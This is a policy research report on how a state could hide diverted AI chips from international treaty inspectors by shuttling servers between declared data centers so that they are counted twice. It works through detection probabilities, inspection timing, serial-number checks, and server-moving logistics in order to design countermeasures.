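# Moving AI chips between data centers to deceive inspectors: how the same hardware could be counted twice, and how to prevent it

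## How the same chips can be counted at two sites

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best-known kind, and the largest models need many thousands of them. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to limit what states and companies may do with these chips, and most of the proposals depend on inspectors being able to count and locate a country's chips. A state that has secretly removed chips from one data center could hide this by bringing in chips from another just before the inspectors arrive and sending them back afterwards. If the inspectors later visit the second data center, they will count the same chips again.

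No agreement of this kind exists yet. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Stanciuc (2026) reported a week earlier that Washington had kept chip export controls out of its proposal for incident alerts (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Anything more binding may depend on inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can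 verify them, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate.

### Why inspectors would count chips

AI software is easy to copy and hide, but the chips are specialized, expensive and made in a small number of factories. Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that if inspectors can account for nearly all of a country's chips and confirm that those chips are doing something harmless, other governments can be confident that no dangerous project is running in secret. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this approach compute accounting. Inspectors subtract the chips they have counted from the country's total to work out how many are missing, so for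 each chip they count twice, there may be another they have not found.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia accelerator) must be in a facility that the state has reported to an international body. Within 120 days, the state submits a register of these chips' location, type and quantity, and their serial numbers where available, which it then updates at least every 90 days. A data center on this register is a declared site, and the chips listed for it are its declared inventory.

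Inspectors at a declared site would mostly look at servers, which are removable machines that often hold eight accelerators each. Servers sit in cabinets called racks. In the newest designs, a whole rack works as a single machine with 72 accelerators.

Fairly small numbers of chips matter under a treaty like this. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of a run's computation), and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit. By the same arithmetic, 100 servers holding 800 H100s would take about two weeks.

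Counting every chip would be a large job. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. It also cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds draw more than 10 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 H100s. The 16-chip limit would also cover far smaller sites. States also limit how often inspectors can enter sensitive buildings. New START, the US–Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, provided for 18 inspections a year, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests this as a precedent for data centers.

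*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, makes about 2,900 inspections a year, and estimates that a similar number could cover the large AI data centers. Baker still proposes that inspectors choose a random sample of chips at each site and ask to see only those, because examining a chip interrupts its work and probably that of its neighbors.

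Random sampling deters cheating because the state does not know which site inspectors will choose, so it has to keep every site in order. This fails if the state can put a site in order after learning that it was chosen. Visiting every site once a year would not be enough either if the visits came one after another, because the state could move hardware between sites from one visit to the next.

### One covering move, step by step

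Suppose a state declares five sites, A to E. Each has 1,000 servers with eight accelerators per server, so there are 40,000 accelerators across the five sites.

1. The state takes 100 servers out of site A and sets them up in a building that it has not declared. Site A now has a gap, meaning chips that are declared at a site but missing from it. Here the gap is 800 chips.
2. The inspectorate draws lots and picks site A.
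3. The state learns of the choice.
4. Staff at site C switch off 100 servers, pull them out of their racks and load them onto trucks. At site A other staff slide them into the empty places. This is the covering move.
5. The inspectors arrive and count 8,000 accelerators, as declared.
6. The inspectors leave, and the trucks take the 100 servers back to site C.

If the inspectors draw site C a month later, no servers are missing there, and they count the borrowed ones a second time. After a full round of visits, their records show 40,000 accelerators at the five sites, but the sites hold only 39,200. A series of such moves is called a "shell game", after the street con in which a swindler moves a pea between three cups.

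Whether the deception works depends on two intervals. Effective notice starts when the state learns, by any means, which site the inspectors will visit, and ends at the count (steps 3 to 5). Relocation time starts with the order to move the chips and ends when they are at the new site, ready to be counted.

The number of servers the state must move depends on how many sites inspectors visit at once, and hardly at all on how many servers it has stolen. If it had taken 100 servers from each of the five sites, 4,000 accelerators in total, it would still need to move only 100 servers to pass an inspection at site A. Borrowing them from site C would leave that site 200 servers short for a few days, which would not matter unless inspectors visited it during that time.

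### Three ways to fill a gap

Borrowing servers from another declared site, as in the example, lets the hidden project keep running through the inspection, but the lending site loses some of its computing power while the servers are away. The method's weakness is that the servers arriving at site A have site C's serial numbers.

The state can instead recall the diverted chips themselves. It shuts down the hidden project, returns the 100 servers to their old places and takes them out again after the visit. The serial numbers and the count at site A are then correct, because these are the machines on the list. The inspectors' only mistake is to assume that the chips were there the week before and will be there the week after. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern, that routine visits may be too infrequent to detect chips "being moved and used", and they propose security cameras and perimeter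 controls. The state loses computing time at each inspection, and moving the servers creates traffic to and from a building whose location it most wants to keep secret.

Finally, the state can fill racks with dummies, such as empty cases, broken machines, or cheaper machines with copied labels. US prosecutors allege a similar scheme in a 2026 smuggling case, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) uses to show what inspectors should guard against. The state can leave dummies in place for months, so it doesn't need advance warning of an inspection or trucks to move chips that day.

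Unlike borrowing and recall, dummies are not covering moves, but they matter because a state that can no longer move real hardware in time has an obvious reason to use them. Staff could also combine the methods, for example by putting site A's serial-number stickers on servers from site C.

### What a covering move needs

The state needs to know early which site will be inspected. It could learn this from an official announcement, a visa application, a flight plan or a leak. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company uploads its inventory list and a map of its racks before the inspection, so it knows a visit is coming even if nobody has named a date. The inspectors' arrival airport can also reveal the site. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If only one declared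 site is near that airport, the state knows the destination when the plane lands. The inspectorate can counter this by keeping the draw secret and naming the site as late as it can.

The relocation time must also be shorter than the effective notice. If moving 100 servers takes 30 hours and the state has only 24 hours' notice, inspectors will find servers missing or still being unloaded. Inspectors can lengthen the relocation time by counting only machines that are installed and running. They can also use simultaneous inspection, timing visits to several sites so that nothing can be moved from one to another between counts. This only prevents moves among the inspected sites, so if inspectors are at A and C, servers could still come from D.

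Using borrowed chips to cover for missing ones also requires that the inspector be unable to tell them apart. An inspector who only counts chips cannot distinguish one H100 from another. A site-bound serial list makes this possible by assigning each chip, by its unique number, to one site at a given time. Serial cross-matching then compares the numbers read at different sites to find any that appear twice or in the wrong place. Such lists have to be compiled. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the US export-control agency's records show cumulative shipments, not which chips are in a given building now. Numbers on a label can also be forged, so they would use serial checks for screening and confirm with attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity, made with a secret key stored inside it.

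Lastly, the deception works only if nobody is watching the exits. A movement freeze forbids any listed item from leaving or entering a site once the inspectorate has announced an inspection. This prohibits covering moves, but a cheating state could ignore it unless someone can see the loading docks. Watching them matters most in the hours before the inspectors arrive, which cameras installed beforehand would cover.

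The countermeasures differ in what they can do against each way of filling a gap:

| Countermeasure | Borrowing from a declared site | Recall from a hidden site | Dummies already in the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice | Works if the trucks cannot arrive in time | Works if the trucks cannot arrive in time | No effect |
| Movement freeze with watched exits | Works from the moment the watch begins | Works from the moment the watch begins | No effect |
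| Simultaneous inspection | Works among the sites visited | No effect | No effect |
| Site-bound serial lists and cross-matching | Work unless the state forges labels | No effect, since the numbers are right | Catch only careless or duplicate labels |
| Attestation | Exposes a borrowed chip under a false label | No effect, since the chips are genuine | Exposes machines that cannot give the proof |

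Better identification of chips does not help prevent recall, so a regime that relied on serial numbers alone would remain vulnerable to it.

### How far existing research covers the problem

There is plenty of research on counting chips for AI verification, but little on moving chips between sites so that they are counted twice. Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations, but the comparison has no category for hardware on loan between sites, simultaneous visits or cross-matching. Koopmanschap and Barten merged similar measures, so a broader category may include these ideas. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors match chip identifiers to declared inventories. The two ways they name to evade a data-center inspection are concealing unauthorized hardware and doctoring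 logs, but they also call for exercises in which one team plays the cheating state, which would probably reveal this deception quickly.

Baker's detailed inspection proposals come closest to addressing double counting. He considers a state that moves chips during a visit into rooms the inspectors will not enter, and he proposes posting inspectors at the exits of rooms and buildings. This deception hides surplus chips, whereas double counting conceals missing ones, but the remedy is much the same. He also proposes that sites keep chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, so that an operator cannot explain any gap by claiming that the chips had just left.

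The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would make it illegal to move chips so that they are counted twice. States would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips and wait for approval, although emergency transfers for safety or security reasons would only have to be reported "as soon as practicable". The treaty also explicitly bans chips from being "rotated among sites to defeat monitoring", but this ban applies only to the small stocks that may remain outside declared sites. Inspectors would still need a way to detect violations of these rules.

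A reasonable explanation for the thin coverage is that the stricter proposals, including this draft, begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips and would probably notice servers being moved. Moving chips so that they are counted twice is a problem for lighter agreements that rely on occasional visits, and for the first months of a strict agreement, before cameras are installed. Only five of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include tamper-proof cameras.

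There are no AI inspectors yet, so nobody has tried to deceive them by moving chips between sites. Evidence on whether this would work has to come from probability theory, the practicalities of moving servers, arms-control treaties and nuclear safeguards, known frauds, and tests of the chips' own identity and location checks.

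## What probability theory says about notice, timing and serial numbers

Suppose a state has declared 20 sites with 10,000 chips each and has secretly emptied two of them. Its register lists 200,000 chips, but the sites hold only 180,000. The inspectorate can make four visits. It picks the sites at random and counts every chip at each one. Finding one empty site would expose the state, so the inspectorate needs to know the probability that at least one visit does so. The IAEA judges its samples in much the same way. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* gives the IAEA's measure as the probability of finding at least one defective item when the defects add up to a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for a bomb.

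If the state cannot replace the missing chips before inspectors count them, the safest way for it to take 20,000 chips is to empty whole sites. If it took 1,000 chips from each of the 20 sites instead, a full count at any one site would reveal the theft.

### Counting chips without reading serial numbers

If the effective notice is longer than the relocation time, the chance of detection is 0%. The state learns which four sites the inspectors have drawn and fills any empty ones with chips from the other 16, so the inspectors find the expected number at each site. In 63% of such rounds, neither empty site is drawn and the state doesn't have to move any chips. In 34%, one is drawn and the state has to move 10,000 chips. In the remaining 3%, both are drawn and it has to move 20,000.

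If the notice is too short to use, the state fails in every round in which it would have needed a covering move. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k sites from n. There are C(20,4) = 4,845 ways to choose four sites from 20, and C(18,4) = 3,060 ways to choose four that are all full. With four simultaneous visits, the chance of detection is therefore

1 − C(18,4)/C(20,4) = 1 − 3,060/4,845 = 36.8%.

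Inspectors who did this once a year would have a 75% chance of catching the state within three years. With six simultaneous visits the chance in a single round is 52%, and with 16 it is 97%.

Four simultaneous visits need four teams. A single team could make the same unannounced visits over a year, but then the state can move chips between visits. Suppose the visits are further apart than the time it takes to move the chips, and the inspectors never return to a site in the same year.

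1. At the first draw, two of the 20 sites are empty. The state escapes with probability 18/20.
2. The site that the inspectors have just left is now safe from them. The state moves its 10,000 chips to one of the empty sites. Of the 19 sites still in the draw only one is empty, so the state escapes again with probability 18/19.
3. After the second visit, the state fills the last empty site in the same way. The gap now sits at two sites that the inspectors have already checked, and the third and fourth visits cannot find it.

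The chance of detection falls to 1 − (18/20)(18/19) = 14.7%. More visits do not raise it, even if the team goes on to all 20 sites, one after another.

The inspectorate can fix most of this by drawing from all 20 sites every time, including those it has just visited. Wherever the state puts the gap, two of the 20 sites are empty at each draw, so the state escapes detection on each visit with probability 0.9. Over four visits, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4%, slightly below 36.8% because the inspectors will sometimes draw the same site twice. Operators would probably ask for a rule that exempts a site from further visits for the rest of the year once it has been inspected, but in this example that rule would cut the chance of detection by more than half.

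### Simultaneous visits after a warning

Visiting sites at the same time stops a state from moving chips between counts, but not from moving them beforehand. If the state has enough notice to do that, it only needs enough chips to fill the sites on the inspectors' list. Here it has 180,000, enough to fill 18 of the 20 sites at 10,000 each. The inspectors would need 19 teams, each visiting a different site at the same time, to find a shortfall, and they would then be certain to find one.

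The threshold is even higher for smaller thefts, because the declared total at the visited sites must exceed the number of chips the state has left. If the state has taken 10,000 chips or fewer, the inspectors have to visit all 20 sites. Secrecy therefore helps far more than extra teams. Four teams have a 36.8% chance of success if the state gets no usable notice, while 18 teams have no chance if it does.

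This is the worst case for the inspectors because it assumes the state can move up to 20,000 chips, or 2,500 eight-chip servers, within the notice period. Whether the state could do this depends on how long it takes to move servers.

### Looking for the same serial number at two sites

Inspectors who compare serial numbers across sites are more likely to detect borrowed chips if they read more of the numbers. Suppose the state shows them the same m chips at two sites, and they read a random fraction f of the serial numbers at each. Each chip has an f² chance of being in both samples, so the inspectors can expect m·f² repeats. The chance of at least one repeat is about 1 − e^(−m·f²).

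For m = 10,000 and f = 1%, the inspectors read 100 numbers at each site. They can expect one repeat and have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If they read 2%, or 200 numbers at each site, they can expect four repeats, and the chance rises to 98%. Doubling f quadruples the expected repeats because it doubles both samples.

The same formula shows that small loans are hard to find. If the state lends only 500 chips, reading 1% of the serial numbers at each site gives a 5% chance of finding a repeated serial number. For a 95% chance, the inspectors must read enough numbers to expect about three repeats, which is 7.7% of them, or about 775 at each site.

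A careful state with usable notice can also avoid showing any chip twice. When the inspectors draw an empty site, the state fills it with chips from a site they have not yet visited and leaves them there. If the inspectors later draw the site that was emptied, the state fills it from another unvisited site. The state has 18 sites' worth of chips with different serial numbers, so it does not have to show any chip again until the inspectors visit a 19th different site. Cross-matching therefore lets one team do over a year what would otherwise take 19 teams on the same day, but it does not help if there are only four visits.

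Checking serial numbers is more useful when inspectors visit without warning. The state reduced detection from 36.8% to 14.7% by filling empty sites with chips from sites the inspectors had already seen, but those chips would now be on record. If inspectors read 2% of the serial numbers at each site, this borrowing would gain the state almost nothing.

### Checking serial numbers against a list for each site

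With a site-bound list, inspectors do not need to see a chip twice, because one reading at the wrong site is enough. If a share q of the chips at a site are foreign, meaning that the list puts them elsewhere, and the inspectors read s numbers at random, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^s.

With q = 5% and s = 60, the probability of detection is 95%. At a site with 10,000 chips, 5% is 500 chips, the number lent in the earlier example. Cross-matching needed about 1,550 readings across two sites to detect that loan with the same confidence, while checking against the list takes 60 readings at one site. If the state has filled an empty site entirely with borrowed chips, the first reading is enough to detect it.

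Arms-control researchers worked out this advantage in the 1980s. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, point out that a complete ban on a weapon is easier to verify than a limit on its number, because seeing even one is clear evidence of a violation. In *Tags* (1990), they explain how tagging the permitted weapons turns a numerical limit into a ban on untagged ones. A site-bound list also bans each chip from every site but one.

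The table gives the chance of detection in the 20-site example. The last column assumes that the state fills gaps only with chips borrowed from other declared sites and does not forge labels.

| How the inspectors make four visits | Counting only | Counting and a site-bound list |
|---|---|---|
| Four different sites, and the state has time to move chips before each count | 0% | 36.8% |
| Four sites at once, no usable notice | 36.8% | 36.8% |
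| Spaced visits, no usable notice, no site visited twice | 14.7% | 36.8% |
| Spaced visits, no usable notice, every draw from all 20 sites | 34.4% | 34.4% |

If the state can bring back the hidden chips themselves, the figures for counting apply even when inspectors have a perfect list of serial numbers. In the first row, the state recalls the chips after the warning. In the third row, it needs no warning. After the inspectors have left a site for the year, the state can send that site's chips to the hidden project and return the project's original chips to the site they came from. Every serial number is then correct at every site that could still be drawn for inspection. Drawing from all 20 sites each time prevents this swap.

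The list also has to be final before the draw. If the state could amend it after learning where the inspectors were going, it would declare that the borrowed chips had moved.

With such a list, inspectors can either read the numbers they find in the racks or pick numbers from the list and ask to see those chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes the second method to check that none of the sampled chips took part in a forbidden training run. Inspectors first match the serial number, which also confirms that the owner still has the chip, and then examine the chip's activity logs and look for tampering. He suggests that the owner could bring the chosen chips to a neutral site, which would keep inspectors out of the data center. That would work for these checks, but it would not show where a chip had been the day before, since the state could fetch it from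 a hidden building. To check location, inspectors would have to name the number when they are already in the server room.

Baker gives a formula for how many chips to ask for. If M of N chips are missing and inspectors want a probability p of choosing at least one of them, they need to ask for log(1 − p)/log(1 − M/N) chips. In the 20-site example, M/N is 10%, so 29 chips give a 95% chance, while counting 40,000 chips at four sites gives a 36.8% chance. But 29 chips drawn at random from the whole list would be spread over 15 or 16 sites, and inspectors would have to reach all of them before the state could react. They would need to visit about as many sites to get the same confidence with full counts, so sampling greatly reduces the number of chips they have to check but barely reduces their travel.

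### Why copied labels defeat both methods

If staff put site A's numbers on site C's chips before loading the trucks, the inspectors at site A read exactly the numbers on the list. When the chips return to site C, staff take the false labels off, so no number appears at both sites. Site A's real chips are in the hidden building, where nobody reads their numbers.

Both formulas work only if there is a mismatch to find. If the labels are perfect copies, the foreign share q and the number of repeats are both zero, however many labels the inspectors read. If staff forgot to relabel 5% of the chips, 60 readings would still reveal the mistake with 95% probability. But the state can print the labels months in advance and take its time checking them.

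Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn the serial number into the chip as well, where inspectors can read it electronically. The number on a false sticker would then not match the one in the chip. The probabilities for cross-matching and site-bound lists hold only if the state cannot copy or change the identifier.

### Choosing dates the state cannot predict

The calculations so far concern which sites inspectors visit, but game theorists have also studied when inspectors should visit. In an inspection game, an inspector with a limited number of visits faces an opponent who plans around them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) analyzes a version in which the opponent sees every visit and knows how many are left. In each period the opponent decides whether to cheat, and the inspector catches him only by visiting in that same period. This fits a state that can bring its chips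 back, because an inspector who came the following month would find no sign that they had been away.

Suppose an inspector can make one visit in two periods. If the visit always came in the same period, the state would cheat in the other. If the state loses as much from a failed attempt as it gains from a successful one, the inspector should visit in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second. The probability is less than one half because the visit stops deterring cheating once it has been made.

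With the same stakes, and with n periods and v visits left, Von Stengel's formula for the probability of a visit in the current period is S(n−1, v−1)/S(n, v), where S(n, v) is the sum C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,v). For four visits in 12 months, this gives 232/794, or 29%, in the first month, slightly less than the 33% if visits were spread evenly. The inspector then recalculates each month from the number of months and visits left. After the fourth visit, the state knows it can do as it likes for the rest of the year without being inspected, which is an argument against small annual quotas.

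Von Stengel finds that the inspectorate does better if it can commit to the random schedule in advance, because the opponent then obeys the rules as long as any visits remain. The inspectorate could therefore publish the odds of a visit, provided it kept the dates secret.

Results from other models seem to conflict on whether random timing matters. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) considers an operator who starts a violation at some point in a year and wants it to stay undiscovered for as long as possible. The inspector makes one surprise visit during the year, and a full inventory at the end finds any remaining violation. If the visit had a fixed date, the best one would be the middle of the year, and the operator could keep a violation hidden for six months. With the best random timing, the average falls to 12/e, or 4.4 months, and the inspector never comes later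 than about seven and a half months into the year.

Yet Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) reach a different answer in *Unannounced Interim Inspections* for an operator who sees each visit and can begin a violation right after it. If inspectors make no errors, the best dates for two visits are one third and two thirds of the way through the year, with no randomness. Predictable spacing does no harm in this model because the operator cannot undo a violation once it has begun, so the next inspector will find it.

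*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models an employer who pays for each inspection and wants the cheapest schedule that keeps a worker from shirking. If shirking leaves permanent evidence, regular inspections are sometimes the cheapest. That changes if the worker can remove the evidence by behaving well just before an inspection, which Ball and Knoepfle call "window-dressing". When evidence disappears quickly enough compared with the rate at which shirking creates it, the only optimal schedule has a constant hazard rate, meaning that an inspection is equally likely on every day, however long ago the last one was.

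A covering move is window-dressing of this kind. Returning chips takes about as long as removing them, so the case for constant-hazard timing is fairly strong, although the model was not built for states or treaties. To average four visits a year, the inspectorate would give each day about a 1.1% chance of a visit. The number of visits would vary, with none in about one year in 55 and five or more in over a third of years. A treaty with a fixed quota of visits could only approximate this timing.

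Field evidence suggests that people learn inspectors' habits. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes an experiment with market vendors selling hake illegally. Hiding the fish was about 3.5 times as common when inspections were both frequent and predictable as under any other combination. Frequent visits gave the vendors more chances to learn the pattern. Under predictable schedules, freezing the fish, another way around the rule, also rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second.

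Inspections can be predictable even when nobody announces them. US nursing homes must have an unannounced inspection at least every 15 months, but *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that 74% of these came between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. Homes made less effort just after an inspection and more as the next became likely. A patient advocacy group cites repeated anecdotal reports of homes moving in staff and supplies beforehand. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that making the timing fully unpredictable would do as much good as 10% more inspections. That gain is modest, but a nursing home needs weeks of sustained effort to prepare for an inspection. A state that could refill a data center in a day or two would benefit more from a predictable date, so unpredictable timing would hinder it more.

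Random timing only prevents the state from preparing weeks or months ahead. It gives no protection if the state learns of a visit two days before and can move the chips in one day. Baker recommends short notice as well as random timing, and a regime would need both.

### Uneven draws, leaks and bad readings

All these figures assume that inspectors are equally likely to choose any site. Inspectors may prefer large sites, or those near an airport, and a state that noticed this would empty sites they were less likely to visit. If each of its two empty sites were half as likely to be chosen as the figures assume, the chance of four spaced visits finding an empty site would fall from 34.4% to 18.5%.

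Sampling within a site can also miss foreign chips, because chips move in groups. If 5% of the chips are foreign, sixty readings give a 95% chance of finding one, provided each reading comes from a different server. An inspector might find it quicker to open eight servers and read all eight chips in each. But if the state has moved whole servers, those 64 readings amount to only eight independent draws, and the chance drops to 34%. If it has moved whole racks, sixty readings from a single 72-chip rack give a 5% chance.

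Reading chips in whole servers also weakens cross-matching. If inspectors read 1% of the chips at each site, their chance of finding a repeat is about 12% with whole servers, compared with 63% with scattered chips. They can do better by reading the servers' own serial numbers. A site with 10,000 chips has 1,250 eight-chip servers, so 100 server numbers are 8% of the total. If the state shows the same servers at two sites, inspectors who read 100 server numbers at each can expect eight repeats and are almost certain to find at least one. The state could respond by moving chips into different server cases, but that would take much more work.

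The chance of detection falls in proportion to the probability of a leak. If there is an even chance that the state learns the whole list of sites in time, four simultaneous visits have an 18.4% chance of detection. Two visits kept secret would have a 19.5% chance. An inspectorate that has to involve more people to make more visits could therefore end up with a lower chance of detection.

Honest mistakes matter most for site-bound lists, where a single number that isn't on the site's list raises an alarm. If inspectors misread one number in 1,000 and take 60 readings at each of four sites, about 21% of rounds at fully compliant sites will produce at least one false alarm. Inspectors need to be able to reread the same chip before anyone can move it. Cross-matching is less sensitive to mistakes, because a misread number causes a false alarm only if it matches another number in the records.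 Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) conclude that planners can ignore false alarms when timing visits, although resolving them may be a nuisance for both sides.

If the site's own staff scan the labels and hand over a file, they can falsify the readings by copying serial numbers from the declared list, and the inspectors will find no mismatch however many chips they sample. To prevent this, the inspectors have to choose the chips after arriving at the site and read the numbers with their own equipment.

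## How long it takes to move servers and racks

A warning helps a state only if it can move its chips before the inspectors count them. Nobody has timed such a move, so estimates have to rest on manufacturers' service manuals, a few well-reported moves and some arithmetic. These suggest that a well-prepared state could cover a shortfall of 10,000 chips from a site 300 km away in about ten hours, and a less prepared one in about a day. Getting the chips running again would take at least several more hours, and possibly several days.

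A covering move is in one way easier than an ordinary data-center move, because the borrowed chips go where identical chips used to be. The rails, power supply and cooling are already there, and staff can leave the network cables ready to plug in.

### Servers with eight accelerators

Eight-chip AI servers slide out of their racks on rails. Staff save the work in progress, shut the server down, unplug its power and network cables and pull it onto a lift. Lenovo requires two people and a lift that can carry 181 kg for some repairs to one of its servers with Nvidia's B200 chips. Most eight-chip servers are air-cooled, so staff don't have to drain any coolant, although some newer ones are liquid-cooled. Smugglers reportedly prefer eight-chip servers because they are easier to transport, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*.

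Packing time depends on how much damage the state is willing to risk. A company would put each server in a padded carton on a pallet. A state in a hurry could wrap the servers in blankets and accept some damage, because an inspector who only counts machines would count broken ones too.

### Racks with 72 accelerators

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 racks each hold 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays of four, along with nine trays of switches that connect the GPUs and a set of power shelves. A GB200 rack weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kW, according to TechRadar. Lenovo lists the GB300's power draw as 135 kW, with peaks of 155 kW. Liquid carries away about 90% of the heat, so the rack needs hoses as well as power cables.

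Most of the cables are for the network. NVIDIA's GB200 user guide (2025) lists eight high-speed ports on each compute tray, or 144 per rack, and each port in use needs a cable. The links among the 72 GPUs run through cable cartridges at the back of the rack, which can stay in place during a move.

To move a whole rack, a crew would have to:

1. save the work and shut down the trays;
2. switch off the power shelves and wait three to five minutes for their capacitors to discharge;
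3. unplug the power and network cables and detach the hoses;
4. blow out the coolant with compressed air;
5. roll the rack to the loading dock and onto a truck.

For step 4, Lenovo's *Remove a manifold from the rack* allows about ten minutes to drain each of the two manifolds, the pipes that distribute coolant inside the rack. That procedure starts with the trays already out, so a full rack may take longer. A hurried crew might skip the draining. Lenovo permits an unpowered GB300 rack filled with deionized water to be kept at 5 °C to 70 °C, so in mild weather the main risk would be a leak during transport.

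The state could also leave the cabinets in place and move only the compute trays, which contain all the GPUs. A GB300 tray weighs 29 kg, so the trays for 10,000 chips weigh about 73 tonnes, compared with 189 tonnes for complete GB200 racks. But technicians would have to prepare each of the 2,500 trays separately. In Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray*, they slide the tray onto a lift, cap its connectors, blow out the coolant for about five minutes and fill the tray with nitrogen. They then pack it in a carton. Each pallet holds at most four cartons, so 10,000 chips need at least 625 pallets.

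Moving trays makes more sense for small gaps. It also means inspectors have to count trays rather than cabinets, because a cabinet missing half its trays looks much like a full one from the end of the aisle. Lenovo requires dummy panels over unused slots, which makes missing trays harder to notice.

A site may be able to fill very small gaps without trucking in chips from elsewhere. Lenovo advises customers to keep spare trays on site, at least 2% of the number in use. At a site with 10,000 chips, that is 50 trays, or 200 chips, which staff could slide into empty slots within a few hours. If a register left out spares, every site would have a small reserve for filling gaps.

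### The newest racks

Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 GPUs in 18 trays. It weighs nearly two tons, and Nvidia expected to deliver the first ones in the second half of 2026, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance-Per-Watt*. The trays are fully liquid-cooled, with no fans, and have circuit boards in place of internal cables and hoses.

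Nvidia says that assembling a compute tray used to take hours and now takes one minute. An Nvidia executive quoted by Fast Company Middle East gives five minutes, down from two to three hours, and StorageReview reports an 18-fold cut from about 100 minutes. Movers would have no reason to assemble trays from parts, so these figures would matter mainly for repairs after a rough journey.

Wccftech's report that installation takes two hours instead of two days is more relevant. If this means a whole rack, the new design greatly shortens the time until the chips run, but it hardly changes how soon they can be in place, because the rack is heavier than before.

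Movable data center modules could shorten both. Crusoe, a data-center company, makes modules the size of a shipping container with power, cooling and GPU racks already installed, according to Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*. Each uses about a megawatt, enough for roughly 500 GB300 chips. Deployment still takes at least three months, but a state that had prepared the foundations and connections at both sites might move a module much faster, with the racks still inside.

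### Chips in place and chips running

Inspectors can count chips as soon as the chips are in their racks. If the inspectors also want to test each chip, the crew must first restore power, cooling and some network connections. Estimates of how long it takes to "install" AI hardware usually include this extra work, so they overstate how long a state needs to deceive an inspector who only counts chips.

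A liquid-cooled tray that was moved without coolant takes extra work to install, starting with filling it. In Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack*, technicians pump in fresh coolant until no more bubbles appear, then open and close a valve several times to release trapped air. They then slide the tray into the rack and reconnect its cables.

Starting the rack is quick if nothing is wrong. In NVIDIA's prescribed sequence for the GB200, technicians turn on the power shelves and wait two minutes for the trays' controllers, then two more for the switch trays. They then start the compute trays and wait another five minutes. Finally, they check that all links are active and every GPU can communicate with the others. If a GPU fails, they reset it and repeat the checks.

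Network cabling takes much longer. Introl, a company that installs AI hardware, reports in *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters* that two people need 2.8 hours to connect one rack's optical fibers with ready-made cables, and 7.5 hours if they make the cables on site. Introl sells this service, so its figures may be biased toward ready-made cables, but it has little reason to overstate how long its own work takes. A crew that only had to plug labeled cables back into the same ports would probably be faster.

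The time inspectors gain therefore depends on the test. Attestation requires a chip to have power, cooling and a single connection to the machine that contains it, so it might add only an hour or two per rack. A calculation that uses every machine at once needs nearly all the cables, and one bad link among thousands could delay it. The operator could credibly say that a few offline machines were being repaired, but not hundreds.

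### Sacramento, December 2022

The best-documented rushed move of this kind is Elon Musk's removal of Twitter's servers from a rented data center in Sacramento, California. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, a manager told him on December 22, 2022, that moving the servers safely to Portland, Oregon, would take six to nine months. Musk demanded that it be done within 90 days, and the next night he diverted his plane to Sacramento to look at the servers himself.

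The site held about 5,200 racks, each weighing 2,500 pounds (1.13 tonnes). Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day Elon Musk Decided To Personally...* quotes Isaacson's account. Musk opened the floor with a pocket knife and unplugged a rack. On Christmas Eve his cousins and other helpers rolled racks onto a truck without crates or padding. They had loaded four by 3 p.m., when the data center's owners heard about it and ordered them to stop. The team continued with a cheap moving company one of the cousins had found online.

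This crew moved about 700 racks in three days starting on December 26, according to Asia Business Daily's *Moving?*. That is about 230 racks a day, and the crew had never done this work before. At the same rate, a crew working around the clock could move the 139 racks needed for 10,000 chips in about 14 hours.

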